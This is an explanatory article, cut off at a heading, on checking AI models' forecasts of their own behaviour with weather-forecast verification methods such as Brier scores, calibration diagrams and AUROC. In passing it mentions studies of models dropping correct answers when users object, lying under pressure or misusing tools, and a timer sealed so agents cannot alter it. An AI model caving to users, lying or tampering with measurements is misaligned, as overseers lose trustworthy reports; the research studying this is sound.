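# Verifying a model's forecasts of its own behaviour

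## What a self-forecast is and how it is checked

A self-forecast is a statement that an AI model makes, before the event, about what it will do or how well it will perform. For example, programmers ask coding agents how long a job will take, and developers ask a chatbot whether it would refuse a dangerous request or how often it would give in to a user who pushes. The outcome is what the model then does, measured separately from the forecast. Accurate self-forecasts would be useful because developers can test a model in only a small share of the situations it will meet, and because an agent that predicts it will fail can pass the job to a stronger system or to a person. Most methods for judging such forecasts come from meteorology. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score that researchers now apply to language models, after meteorologists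 had argued for more than half a century about how to check weather forecasts.

### Four forms of self-forecast

The simplest self-forecast is a yes or a no. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons and fraud, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. For each request, the model first stated whether it would refuse. Gondil then gave it the same request in a fresh conversation and recorded the response. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecast correctly 95.7 per cent of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 80.0 per cent.

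A model's forecast can also be a probability. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested models on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then attempted the task 32 times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88 per cent chance of success and failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, made the same forecast for that task and succeeded 26 times.

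Some questions concern a rate over many cases. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would drop a correct answer when a user objected to it. The cases were multiple-choice exam questions, and the rate was measured separately for each subject. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B forecast 0 per cent for every subject, but some of its measured rates were higher.

The fourth form of self-forecast is an amount. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed a separate run of each task with no time limit. Forecasts by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were typically off by a factor of 2.6, which would mean forecasting about 26 minutes or about 4 for a ten-minute task. The typical factor was 2.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Most forecasts were too long.

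A more detailed forecast can be converted into a less detailed one, but not the other way round. *David B. Stephenson's proposed classification scheme for forecasts* describes these conversions for weather, where a temperature forecast or a probability becomes a yes-or-no forecast once someone picks a threshold. Similarly, a forecast that a job will take 15 minutes implies a "yes" to whether it will finish within 20. But a model's "yes, I will succeed" can't be converted back into a probability, because it could mean 51 per cent or 99.

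### What makes a self-forecast checkable

The event being forecast needs a precise definition, because small changes in the definition can reverse a result. Gondil sorted responses into full refusals, partial refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. When partial refusals counted as refusals, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 forecast its own behaviour correctly 88.9 per cent of the time and beat Llama. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the same forecasts and responses fell to 56.8 per cent, below Llama's, which stayed at 79.7 per cent. GPT-5.2 often declines one part of a request and helps with another, whereas Llama tends to either refuse or comply in full, so the definition affects GPT-5.2's score much more than Llama's.

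The forecast also has to come before the attempt, which is hard to ensure because many current models write hidden reasoning before they reply. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. A reasoning model could solve a task in its hidden reasoning before giving its forecast, so the researchers set the reasoning allowance to zero for these tasks.

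Next, the outcome should come from a fresh session in which the model cannot see its forecast. Otherwise, the model might fit its behaviour to the forecast, for example by refusing a task because it had just said it would. The model should also have no access to the measuring instrument. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran their timer outside the sealed environment in which the agent worked, so the agent could look at a clock but could not see or alter the recorded time. One drawback, which Gondil acknowledges, is that a fresh session leaves out the conversation history that models have in everyday use.

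Finally, the check needs enough cases. A single failure after a forecast of 88 per cent proves very little, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 88 per cent will see a failure about 12 times in 100. Chance alone moves the observed success rate by about 10 percentage points over ten such forecasts (one standard deviation, the square root of 0.88 × 0.12 / 10), and by about 3 over a hundred. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, recommends error bounds on every verification result, especially for rare events, where the sample is usually small.

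### Outcomes that vary from run to run

A language model normally produces text by random sampling, so the same model can succeed at a task in one session and fail at it in the next. For many self-forecasts, the correct answer is therefore a probability, which researchers can only estimate by having the model repeat the task.

The two forecasts of 88 per cent show why repeated attempts are needed. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81 per cent, with a standard error of about 7 points. Its forecast is one standard error from the measured rate, so the data are consistent with it. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none of 32. If its true success rate were above roughly 9 per cent, it would fail all 32 attempts less than one time in twenty, so its forecast was far too high. If each model had made a single attempt, one succeeding and the other failing, the results would not have been enough to say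 with any confidence that one forecast was sound and the other badly wrong.

Variation also limits how accurate any forecaster can be. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 30 per cent of the time, at random. The best yes-or-no forecast is "I will comply", which will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Consistent with this, Gondil found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts were right 98.8 per cent of the time for requests it refused at most 20 per cent of the time, and 77.8 per cent of the time for those it refused between 20 and 40 per cent of the time. At least part of that drop probably reflects variation in the model's behaviour, which self-knowledge would not remove.

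Blandfort and Pawar account for error in the measured rates by estimating a noise ceiling for each model and behaviour, which is the highest correlation with those rates that a perfect forecaster could reach. They discard combinations of model and behaviour where the behaviour was too noisy or too uniform to rank. Runtime studies are less advanced in this respect. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mostly did not repeat runs, so an unknown part of each forecasting error in their data may be ordinary variation between runs.

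### Pairs of forecasts and outcomes

Forecast verification is the study of forecasts paired with what happened. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, built the subject on the joint distribution of the two, which is a table of how often each forecast occurred together with each outcome. *Forecast verification* has an invented example, a year of daily rain forecasts:

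| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "rain" | 82 | 38 | 120 |
| Forecast "no rain" | 23 | 222 | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The table can be read by row or by column. Along the top row, rain fell on 82 of the 120 days with a rain forecast, or 68 per cent, which is what someone who has the forecast wants to know. Down the left column, the forecaster had predicted rain on 82 of the 105 wet days, or 78 per cent, which measures how well the forecasts picked out the rain. Both figures are correct, but each describes only part of the forecaster's performance. A single summary number can hide even more. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) point out that a forecaster who predicts the yearly average temperature every day has no bias but is of little use.

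The bottom row holds the base rate, which is how often the event happens across all the cases studied. It rained on 105 days of 365, so the base rate of rain is 29 per cent. For self-forecasts, the base rate depends on the model and the set of tasks. Qwen3.5-9B solved 42.0 per cent of attempts on one of the two terminal benchmarks that Suvarna and colleagues used and 21.6 per cent on the harder one. A high rate of correct forecasts means little without the base rate. Gondil puts the refusal rate for the "borderline" requests at 0.3 per cent, so a model that forecast "I will comply" every time, without examining the requests, would have been right about almost all of them.

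Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three senses in which a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happened. Value is the benefit that a decision maker gains by using the forecasts. *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but hardly any value. Brooks and Doswell point out that consistency is difficult for outsiders to check, because they seldom have access to what the forecaster really thought. Consistency is still one reason to ask for probabilities, since a forecaster who is 60 per cent sure cannot report that judgement with a "yes" or "no". Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy as saying that ignoring uncertainty is "an extreme form of inconsistency".

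### The Brier score

For probabilities, the usual measure of quality is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated in case i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. A forecaster who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

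If a model forecasts an 88 per cent chance of success and then succeeds, the difference is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12, and its square is 0.014. If it makes the same forecast and fails, the squared difference is 0.88², or 0.774. The Brier score for the two forecasts together is (0.014 + 0.774) / 2 = 0.394. Squaring penalises confident errors heavily, so the failure adds more than fifty times as much to the score as the success.

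Over GLM-5.2's 26 successes and 6 failures, its forecast of 88 per cent has an average Brier score of 0.157. A forecast equal to the measured success rate, 81.25 per cent, would still have scored 0.152. For a forecast p and a success rate r over repeated attempts, the average score is (p − r)² + r(1 − r), and only the first term depends on the forecast. A Brier score computed against single attempts therefore includes the model's run-to-run variation, while one computed against success rates leaves it out, so the two are not comparable even for the same forecasts.

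On the easier of their benchmarks, Suvarna and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and between 0.30 and 0.40 for the two small models. The small models would have done better by saying 50 per cent every time. Scores in Brier's own article are twice as large as modern ones because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which gave a scale from 0 to 2. His ten sample forecasts score 0.19 on that scale and about 0.095 on the modern one. He wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs.

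### Before the attempt and after the answer

Much of the research on confidence in language models examines how sure a model is of an answer it has already given. Barkan and colleagues call this after-the-fact confidence and contrast it with in-advance confidence. Only in-advance confidence is a self-forecast. The two can differ widely within one model. Qwen3.5-9B solved one terminal task once in 32 attempts. Beforehand, it had correctly rated success as unlikely, though its estimate of 18 per cent was too high. Shown its 32 finished attempts, it judged 31 of them successful. Barkan and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

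The difference is reversed for time. After a run, GPT-5.6 Sol could typically say how long it had taken to within about 7 per cent, while its forecasts were off by a factor of nearly four. But the record of a finished run contains timestamps. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the time cues, Sol's estimates of past runs were typically off by a factor of 5.4. An accurate answer about a past run may therefore show only that the answer was in the transcript.

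Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic made the same distinction at the start of this research, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They defined P(True) as the probability that a particular proposed answer is correct, and P(IK), for "I know", as the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before any answer is proposed. To find the true value of P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each question and took the share that were correct, so 20 correct answers gave a value of 0.67. They considered asking the model to state its confidence in words, saw no major gains in early experiments, and instead trained an extra output on the model to produce P(IK) directly.

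The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, learned to forecast well whether it would answer trivia questions correctly, with a Brier score of 0.151 on questions it had not seen. The skill carried over unevenly to other tasks. On a test that asks for the missing last word of a passage, the version trained only on trivia scored 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50 per cent. Training on a mix of tasks that included this one lowered the score to 0.108. Kadavath and colleagues also report a warning from the researcher Owain Evans that a high P(IK) need not mean the model has the relevant knowledge. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick numbers at random and be right about three times in four, without knowing what a composite number is.

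Since then, researchers have moved from short answers to long tasks and to conduct. Barkan and colleagues asked agents for a new estimate after every step of software repairs that could take up to 70 steps. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would lie under pressure or misuse a tool.

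## Reliability: whether stated probabilities match what happens

A forecaster is reliable, or calibrated, if the events it calls 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. Reliability matters to anyone who acts on the forecasts. If an overseer lets an agent work alone only when the agent forecasts a 90 per cent chance of success, but the agent then succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the overseer gets four times as many failures as expected.

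Take an invented agent that makes 100 forecasts of success and uses only three probabilities:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Successes | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All (mean 0.69) | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency on the vertical axis against the stated probability on the horizontal axis. This agent has three points, at (0.3, 0.15), (0.6, 0.40) and (0.9, 0.60). A perfectly reliable forecaster's points would lie on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. All three of the agent's points lie below the diagonal, so its stated probabilities are too high, and the gap widens as the stated probability rises. According to *Forecast verification*, such diagrams often also show the number of cases behind each point, since a point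 based on three cases otherwise looks the same as one based on three hundred.

### Overconfidence and expected calibration error

Two numbers summarise the diagram. Overconfidence is the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate:

Overconfidence = 0.69 − 0.45 = 0.24

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group, or bin:

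ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − oₖ| = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.24

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in bin k, N is the total, fₖ is the mean forecast in the bin and oₖ is the observed frequency.

The two numbers are the same for this agent because all its errors are in the same direction. But an agent that made 50 forecasts of 0.9 and 50 of 0.7, and succeeded 40 times in each group, would have an overconfidence of zero and an ECE of 0.10.

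ECE doesn't show whether the probabilities were too high or too low, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured overconfidence as well as ECE in 11 models. The models stated their confidence in an answer rather than forecasting their success before an attempt, but both measures are calculated the same way in either case. In one test, each model was given a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and stated the chance that the guess would be right to within a set number of years. The true chance came from official life tables. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had similar ECEs, 0.085 and 0.063, but GPT-4o's mean confidence was 5 percentage points too high and Sonnet 4's was 4 points too low.

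Overconfidence also depends on how hard the task is. When a guess had to be right to within one year, the 11 models' mean confidence was 34.2 per cent, but their true chance of being right was 9.6 per cent. On easier versions they tended to be underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and find it in people too. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that difficulty changes accuracy more than confidence. A model's overconfidence on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its overconfidence on a harder or easier one.

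Some researchers define overconfidence differently. *V-ECE* (2026) divides calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, and counts a forecaster as overconfident when it assigns too high a probability to whichever outcome it thinks more likely. The invented agent's forecasts of 0.3 put the chance of failure at 70 per cent, and it failed 85 per cent of the time, so by this definition those forecasts were underconfident. The agent's calibration error of 0.24 would split into 0.21 of overconfidence and 0.03 of underconfidence. For self-forecasts, the simple difference between the stated probability of success and the actual success rate is usually more useful, because an overseer mainly wants to know whether the agent will succeed less often than it forecasts.

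### Small samples and arbitrary bins

The agent's point at 0.6 rests on only 30 forecasts. Twelve successes in 30 are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.25 to 0.58 (a 95 per cent interval), so the agent could be very overconfident at that level or nearly reliable. The evidence of overconfidence at 0.3 is weaker still, because three successes in 20 are compatible with rates from about 0.05 to 0.36, a range that includes the stated 0.3. Only the point at 0.9 is strong evidence of overconfidence, because 30 successes in 50 are compatible with rates between 0.46 and 0.72, well below the stated 0.9.

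Chance also inflates ECE, because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, so random errors in different bins can't cancel. If the invented agent were perfectly reliable, its 100 forecasts would still have an ECE of about 0.05 on average. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) finds that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, this bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

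Wide bins create the opposite problem. Putting the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.7 from the earlier example into one bin would cancel their errors and lower the ECE from 0.10 to zero. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) works out the best compromise for bins that hold equal numbers of cases. With m bins and n cases, the variance of each observed frequency grows in proportion to m/n, while the squared error from grouping different forecasts together shrinks in proportion to 1/m². Their sum is smallest when m grows in proportion to the cube root of n, so with eight times as many cases, the best number of bins only doubles.

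Researchers usually pick a round number of bins, and the choice can greatly change the reliability diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins of equal width, and the three diagrams looked drastically different.

The choice of bins matters especially for language models because they state so few distinct values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78 and 92 per cent of its replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68 per cent of questions, and was right on 79 per cent of those. When so many replies share a value, moving the edge of a bin can shift hundreds of cases into a different bin. On one set of exam questions, the ECE of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was 0.115 with ten bins,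 0.132 with 15 and 0.145 with 20. With ten bins of equal size, it was 0.078. For a model that uses few values, the simplest solution is to give each value its own bin, as in the invented table.

### Consistency bars and monotone regression

Meteorologists have developed remedies for both problems. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) proposed consistency bars, which show how far each point could stray from the diagonal by chance if the forecasts were reliable. To draw them, a researcher keeps the forecasts, simulates outcomes at the stated probabilities, and recalculates the observed frequencies. The researcher repeats this many times, and each bar covers the range that contains, for example, 95 per cent of the simulated frequencies for that point.

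For the invented agent, the bar for forecasts of 0.9 runs from about 0.82 to 0.98, and the observed frequency of 0.60 is far below it. The bar for forecasts of 0.6 runs from about 0.43 to 0.77, and the observed frequency of 0.40 is just below it. The bar for forecasts of 0.3 runs from about 0.10 to 0.50, and the observed frequency of 0.15 is inside it. So the diagram gives strong evidence of overconfidence for forecasts of 0.9, some for forecasts of 0.6 and hardly any for forecasts of 0.3.

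Bars of this kind assume that the cases are independent. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010) showed in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables* that this assumption can mislead. Windy hours tend to follow windy hours, so even perfectly reliable wind forecasts stray further from the diagonal than the bars allow. Self-forecasts have a similar problem when many tasks come from the same code repository, or when a researcher rewords each request several times, because a hundred such cases may contain no more information than thirty unrelated ones.

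Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid arbitrary bins by deriving them from the data. They assume that the chance of the event never falls as the forecast rises. They use monotone (or isotonic) regression, which sorts the forecasts and starts with one bin for each distinct value. It merges two neighbouring bins whenever the observed frequency falls from one to the next, and continues until the frequencies never fall.

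The observed frequencies in the invented table, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.60, already rise with the forecast, so no bins need merging. Suppose instead that the agent's 30 middle forecasts had been 15 of 0.55, with seven successes, and 15 of 0.65, with five. The observed frequency would fall from 0.47 to 0.33, and the method would treat the fall as noise and merge the two groups into one bin with a frequency of 0.40. In simulations, the method estimated the true frequencies more accurately than the usual ways of binning in nearly every setting. A very small number of ordinary bins did slightly better when the true frequencies barely changed with the forecast.

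### Forecasts of refusal

Gondil's study of refusals also measured how reliable the four models' forecasts were. Each of the 300 requests came in three wordings, and the study collected 3,754 pairs of forecast and outcome. For each forecast, the model said "yes" or "no" and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares that confidence with how often the forecasts were right.

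| Model | Correct forecasts | ECE | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 3.25 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 3.29 | −0.86 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two kinds of case apart from how readily they give one answer rather than the other. The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model had forecast. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it had wrongly forecast a refusal. Then:

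d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A sensitivity of zero means that the model forecasts refusal equally often for requests it will answer and requests it will refuse. A negative bias means that it tends to forecast refusal, and a positive bias means that it tends to forecast compliance.

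Llama had the least reliable forecasts of the four, yet its sensitivity was about the same as Sonnet 4.5's. With a sensitivity of 3.29 and no bias, its forecasts would have been right about 95 per cent of the time, instead of 80 per cent. The formulas imply that Llama predicted about 99 per cent of its refusals but also predicted refusal for about 22 per cent of the requests it answered. Gondil's accuracy figures suggest that this false alarm rate was even higher, because Llama forecast correctly on only 68.7 per cent of the requests it consistently answered.

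A model can be good at distinguishing requests it will refuse from those it will comply with, and still be unreliable. Suppose it refuses 40 requests out of 100, and forecasts refusal for all 40 and for 19 of the other 60. Its forecasts of compliance are always right, but its forecasts of refusal are right only 40 times out of 59, or 68 per cent of the time. An overseer who treated each "I will refuse" as certain would be wrong about a third of the time. An overseer with records of past forecasts could correct for this by recalibration, which here means reading "I will refuse" as a 68 per cent chance of refusal, because that is how often refusal has followed it before.

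### Using confidence to route requests

Gondil suggests accepting a model's forecast when it gives the top confidence rating and sending the other cases to a person. The last column below follows from the published figures:

| Model | Forecasts with top rating | Correct with top rating | Correct with lower ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 98.3% | about 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.2% | 96.4% | about 87% |
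| GPT-5.2 | 87.0% | 89.8% | about 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.1% | 76.3% | about 94% |

This would work well for Sonnet 4.5, because a person would check only about 15 per cent of the cases, which include most of the errors. It would help less with GPT-5.2, since 80 per cent of its errors came with the top confidence rating. For Llama it would be counterproductive, because its lower-confidence forecasts were right more often, so a person would be checking the ones that least needed it. Monotone regression assumes that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises, so it would merge most or all of Llama's ratings into one bin and hide the reversal.

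Gondil doesn't explain how the ratings from 1 to 5 became probabilities, and the ECE depends on that step. If the top rating counts as certainty, Llama's top-rated forecasts contribute 0.791 × (1 − 0.763) = 0.19 of its total ECE of 0.216.

### Requests that a model sometimes refuses

Forecasts were much worse for requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. GPT-5.2's sensitivity was 1.78 for requests it consistently answered and 0.51 for those it usually answered. Across the four models, Gondil reports sensitivities of 1.5 to 2.8 for the clear cases and 0.5 to 2.1 for the mixed ones.

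At least some of this fall seems to come from the method. Each request has three wordings, and the requests that a model "consistently answered" are those it never refused in any wording. These requests have no hit rate, because there were no refusals to forecast. Gondil uses a standard correction for extreme rates, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of refusals, so the hit rate becomes exactly 0.5 whatever the model forecast. GPT-5.2 was right on 96.4 per cent of these requests, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.8 after the correction. The figure of 1.78 therefore probably reflects only how rarely GPT-5.2 wrongly forecast a refusal, and it isn't comparable with the 0.51.

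Accuracy is easier to interpret. When a model refused one of a request's three wordings, always forecasting compliance would be right 67 per cent of the time. On these requests, Sonnet 4.5 was right 77.8 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4 75.0, GPT-5.2 66.0 and Llama 55.6. The Claude models may have detected which wordings they would refuse, but each had fewer than 40 requests where it refused some wordings and not others, so their lead over that baseline could be due to chance.

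The three wordings also explain why almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 per cent. One refusal in three is 33 per cent and two in three is 67, so the design could hardly have produced a rate in that range. The lack of such rates is therefore weak evidence for Gondil's conclusion that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous.

Testing each request in three wordings also affects the error bounds. The published interval for Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, 94.4 to 96.9 per cent, is about what 900 independent cases would give. If the three forecasts for each request were always all right or all wrong, there would in effect be only 300 cases, and the interval would be roughly 93 to 98 per cent. This wider interval is still far above Llama's accuracy, but it overlaps with Sonnet 4's.

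The ranking of the models is less certain because GPT-5.2 falls below Llama when only full refusals count as refusals. The Claude models also lose at least 15 points, which would leave Sonnet 4.5's accuracy at about 81 per cent at most, close to Llama's 79.7.

### Always forecasting the base rate

A forecaster can be perfectly reliable and still have little use. Suppose someone knows only that the invented agent succeeds on 45 tasks in 100, and forecasts 0.45 for every task. The reliability diagram then has a single point, on the diagonal, and overconfidence and ECE are both zero. But because the forecasts are all the same, they don't help an overseer decide which tasks to give the agent. The agent's own forecasts have an ECE of 0.24, but they do help with that decision, because the agent succeeded four times as often on tasks where it forecast 0.9 as on tasks where it forecast 0.3.

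Meteorologists call this method climatology, which means forecasting the long-run average every day. Pinson and colleagues describe it as well calibrated but without resolution, the ability to tell cases apart. Zhu and Ebert treat reliability and resolution as independent, and note that statistical correction can fix poor reliability but can't add resolution. On that view, the overconfident agent is a better starting point than the forecaster that always gives 0.45.

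ECE has the same weakness when a model is nearly always right. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a highly accurate model can get a deceptively low ECE by stating high confidence every time. In the refusal study, a forecaster as accurate as Sonnet 4.5 could have got an ECE of 0.043, lower than Sonnet 4's, by claiming certainty about every request.

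*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL, a small model that answers questions about images, and compared the confidence it stated in words with an internal measure of its confidence in the same answers. On clear images, the two looked the same in a reliability diagram. But the internal measure ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 92 per cent of the time, while the stated confidence did so 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

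## Resolution: whether the forecasts tell cases apart

Resolution is how much the observed frequencies differ between cases given different forecasts. The invented agent's forecasts have some resolution, because its success rate rose from 15 per cent at a forecast of 0.3 to 60 per cent at 0.9. If it had succeeded on 45 per cent of tasks at every forecast level, its forecasts would have no resolution, and an overseer could ignore them.

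### Splitting the Brier score into three terms

The Brier score depends on both reliability and resolution. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to separate them. As before, fₖ is the forecast in bin k and oₖ is the observed frequency. The weight wₖ is the share of all forecasts that fall in the bin, and ō is the base rate.

Start with a single bin in which every forecast is the same. A share oₖ of the cases are successes, each with a squared error of (1 − fₖ)², and the rest are failures, each with a squared error of fₖ². The average squared error in the bin is therefore:

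oₖ(1 − fₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)fₖ² = (fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

Averaging over all the bins gives the Brier score:

Brier score = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² + Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)

The sum on the left is the reliability term. The sum on the right is the variation in outcomes that remains inside the bins. It equals the total variation in outcomes minus the variation between bins:

Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ) = ō(1 − ō) − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)²

This holds because the weighted average of the oₖ is ō, so Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² equals Σ wₖoₖ² − ō². Substituting it into the Brier score gives Murphy's decomposition:

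Brier score = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Brier score = reliability term − resolution term + uncertainty term

The agent's 100 forecasts, with a base rate of 0.45, give these figures:

| Stated probability | Share of forecasts | Observed frequency | Part of reliability term | Part of resolution term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.0450 | 0.0113 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.0120 | 0.0008 |
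| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.0045 | 0.0180 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.0615 | 0.0300 |

The uncertainty term is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, so the Brier score is 0.0615 − 0.0300 + 0.2475 = 0.279. Scoring the forecasts one by one gives the same result. The squared errors add up to 16.5 for the 50 forecasts of 0.9, 8.4 for the 30 forecasts of 0.6 and 3.0 for the 20 forecasts of 0.3, for a total of 27.9 over 100 forecasts.

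Most of the agent's resolution comes from its 20 forecasts of 0.3, although its forecasts of 0.9 cause most of its unreliability. The low forecasts are the most informative because the agent does much worse than usual on the tasks that received them.

### What the terms mean for an overseer

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the three terms can also be calculated by comparing Brier scores. The agent's own forecasts score 0.279. Recalibrated forecasts, which replace each stated probability with its observed frequency, score 0.2175. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.2475.

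The uncertainty term, 0.2475, is the score for always forecasting the base rate. It depends on the agent and the tasks, and better forecasting can't change it. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.0475 when the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

The reliability term is the agent's score minus the recalibrated score, 0.279 − 0.2175 = 0.0615. It measures what an overseer loses by taking the stated probabilities at face value. Recalibration can remove most of this loss. Despite its name, the term is near zero for a highly reliable forecaster.

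The resolution term is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, 0.2475 − 0.2175 = 0.0300. It measures how much the forecasts improve on the base rate once the overseer has recalibrated them, so a larger term is better.

The agent's reliability term is about twice its resolution term, so an overseer would get a worse Brier score by believing its forecasts than by ignoring them. But the forecasts are useful after recalibration. Suppose the overseer wants to give the agent only the tasks on which it will probably succeed. An overseer who takes the forecasts at face value would assign the 80 tasks rated 0.6 or 0.9, and the agent would fail 38 of them. After recalibration, the overseer would assign only the 50 tasks rated 0.9, because only those have a success rate above one half, and the agent would fail 20.

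Resolution is also the variance of the recalibrated forecasts, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) points out. The square root of 0.0300 is 0.17, so the agent's recalibrated forecasts typically differ from its base rate by about 17 percentage points.

The resolution term can't be larger than the uncertainty term. The two are equal only if tasks given the same forecast all succeed or all fail. The agent's resolution is 12 per cent of this maximum. However, random variation between runs can make the maximum unattainable. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on half its tasks and a 20 per cent chance on the other half, even a forecaster who knows these probabilities exactly has a resolution of only 0.09, compared with an uncertainty of 0.25. Low resolution can therefore mean that the agent doesn't know which tasks it will fail, or that its failures are mostly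 random. Distinguishing between these explanations requires repeated attempts at each task.

### AUROC

AUROC is another common measure of how well forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. The figures of 92 and 49 per cent for Qwen2-VL's two measures of confidence are AUROCs. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold for predicting success changes.

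The invented agent had 45 successes and 55 failures, which make 45 × 55 = 2,475 pairs. The success had the higher forecast in 1,254 pairs, the two forecasts were equal in 867, and the failure had the higher forecast in 354. So:

AUROC = (1,254 + 867/2) / 2,475 = 0.68

Mason and Weigel's *A Generic Forecast Verification Framework for Administrative Purposes* recommends this kind of calculation for explaining forecast quality to the public. Their example is Finley's tornado forecasts, which were right almost 97 per cent of the time. Someone who forecast "no tornado" every day would have been right even more often. But given one day with a tornado and one without, Finley's forecasts would identify the tornado day about 76 per cent of the time, while the constant forecast would do so 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

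AUROC uses only the order of the forecasts, so recalibrating the agent's 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15 leaves the AUROC at 0.68. *Forecast verification* therefore describes it as a measure of potential usefulness. Forecasts with a high AUROC could be useful after calibration, even if they are badly biased now.

### How AUROC differs from resolution

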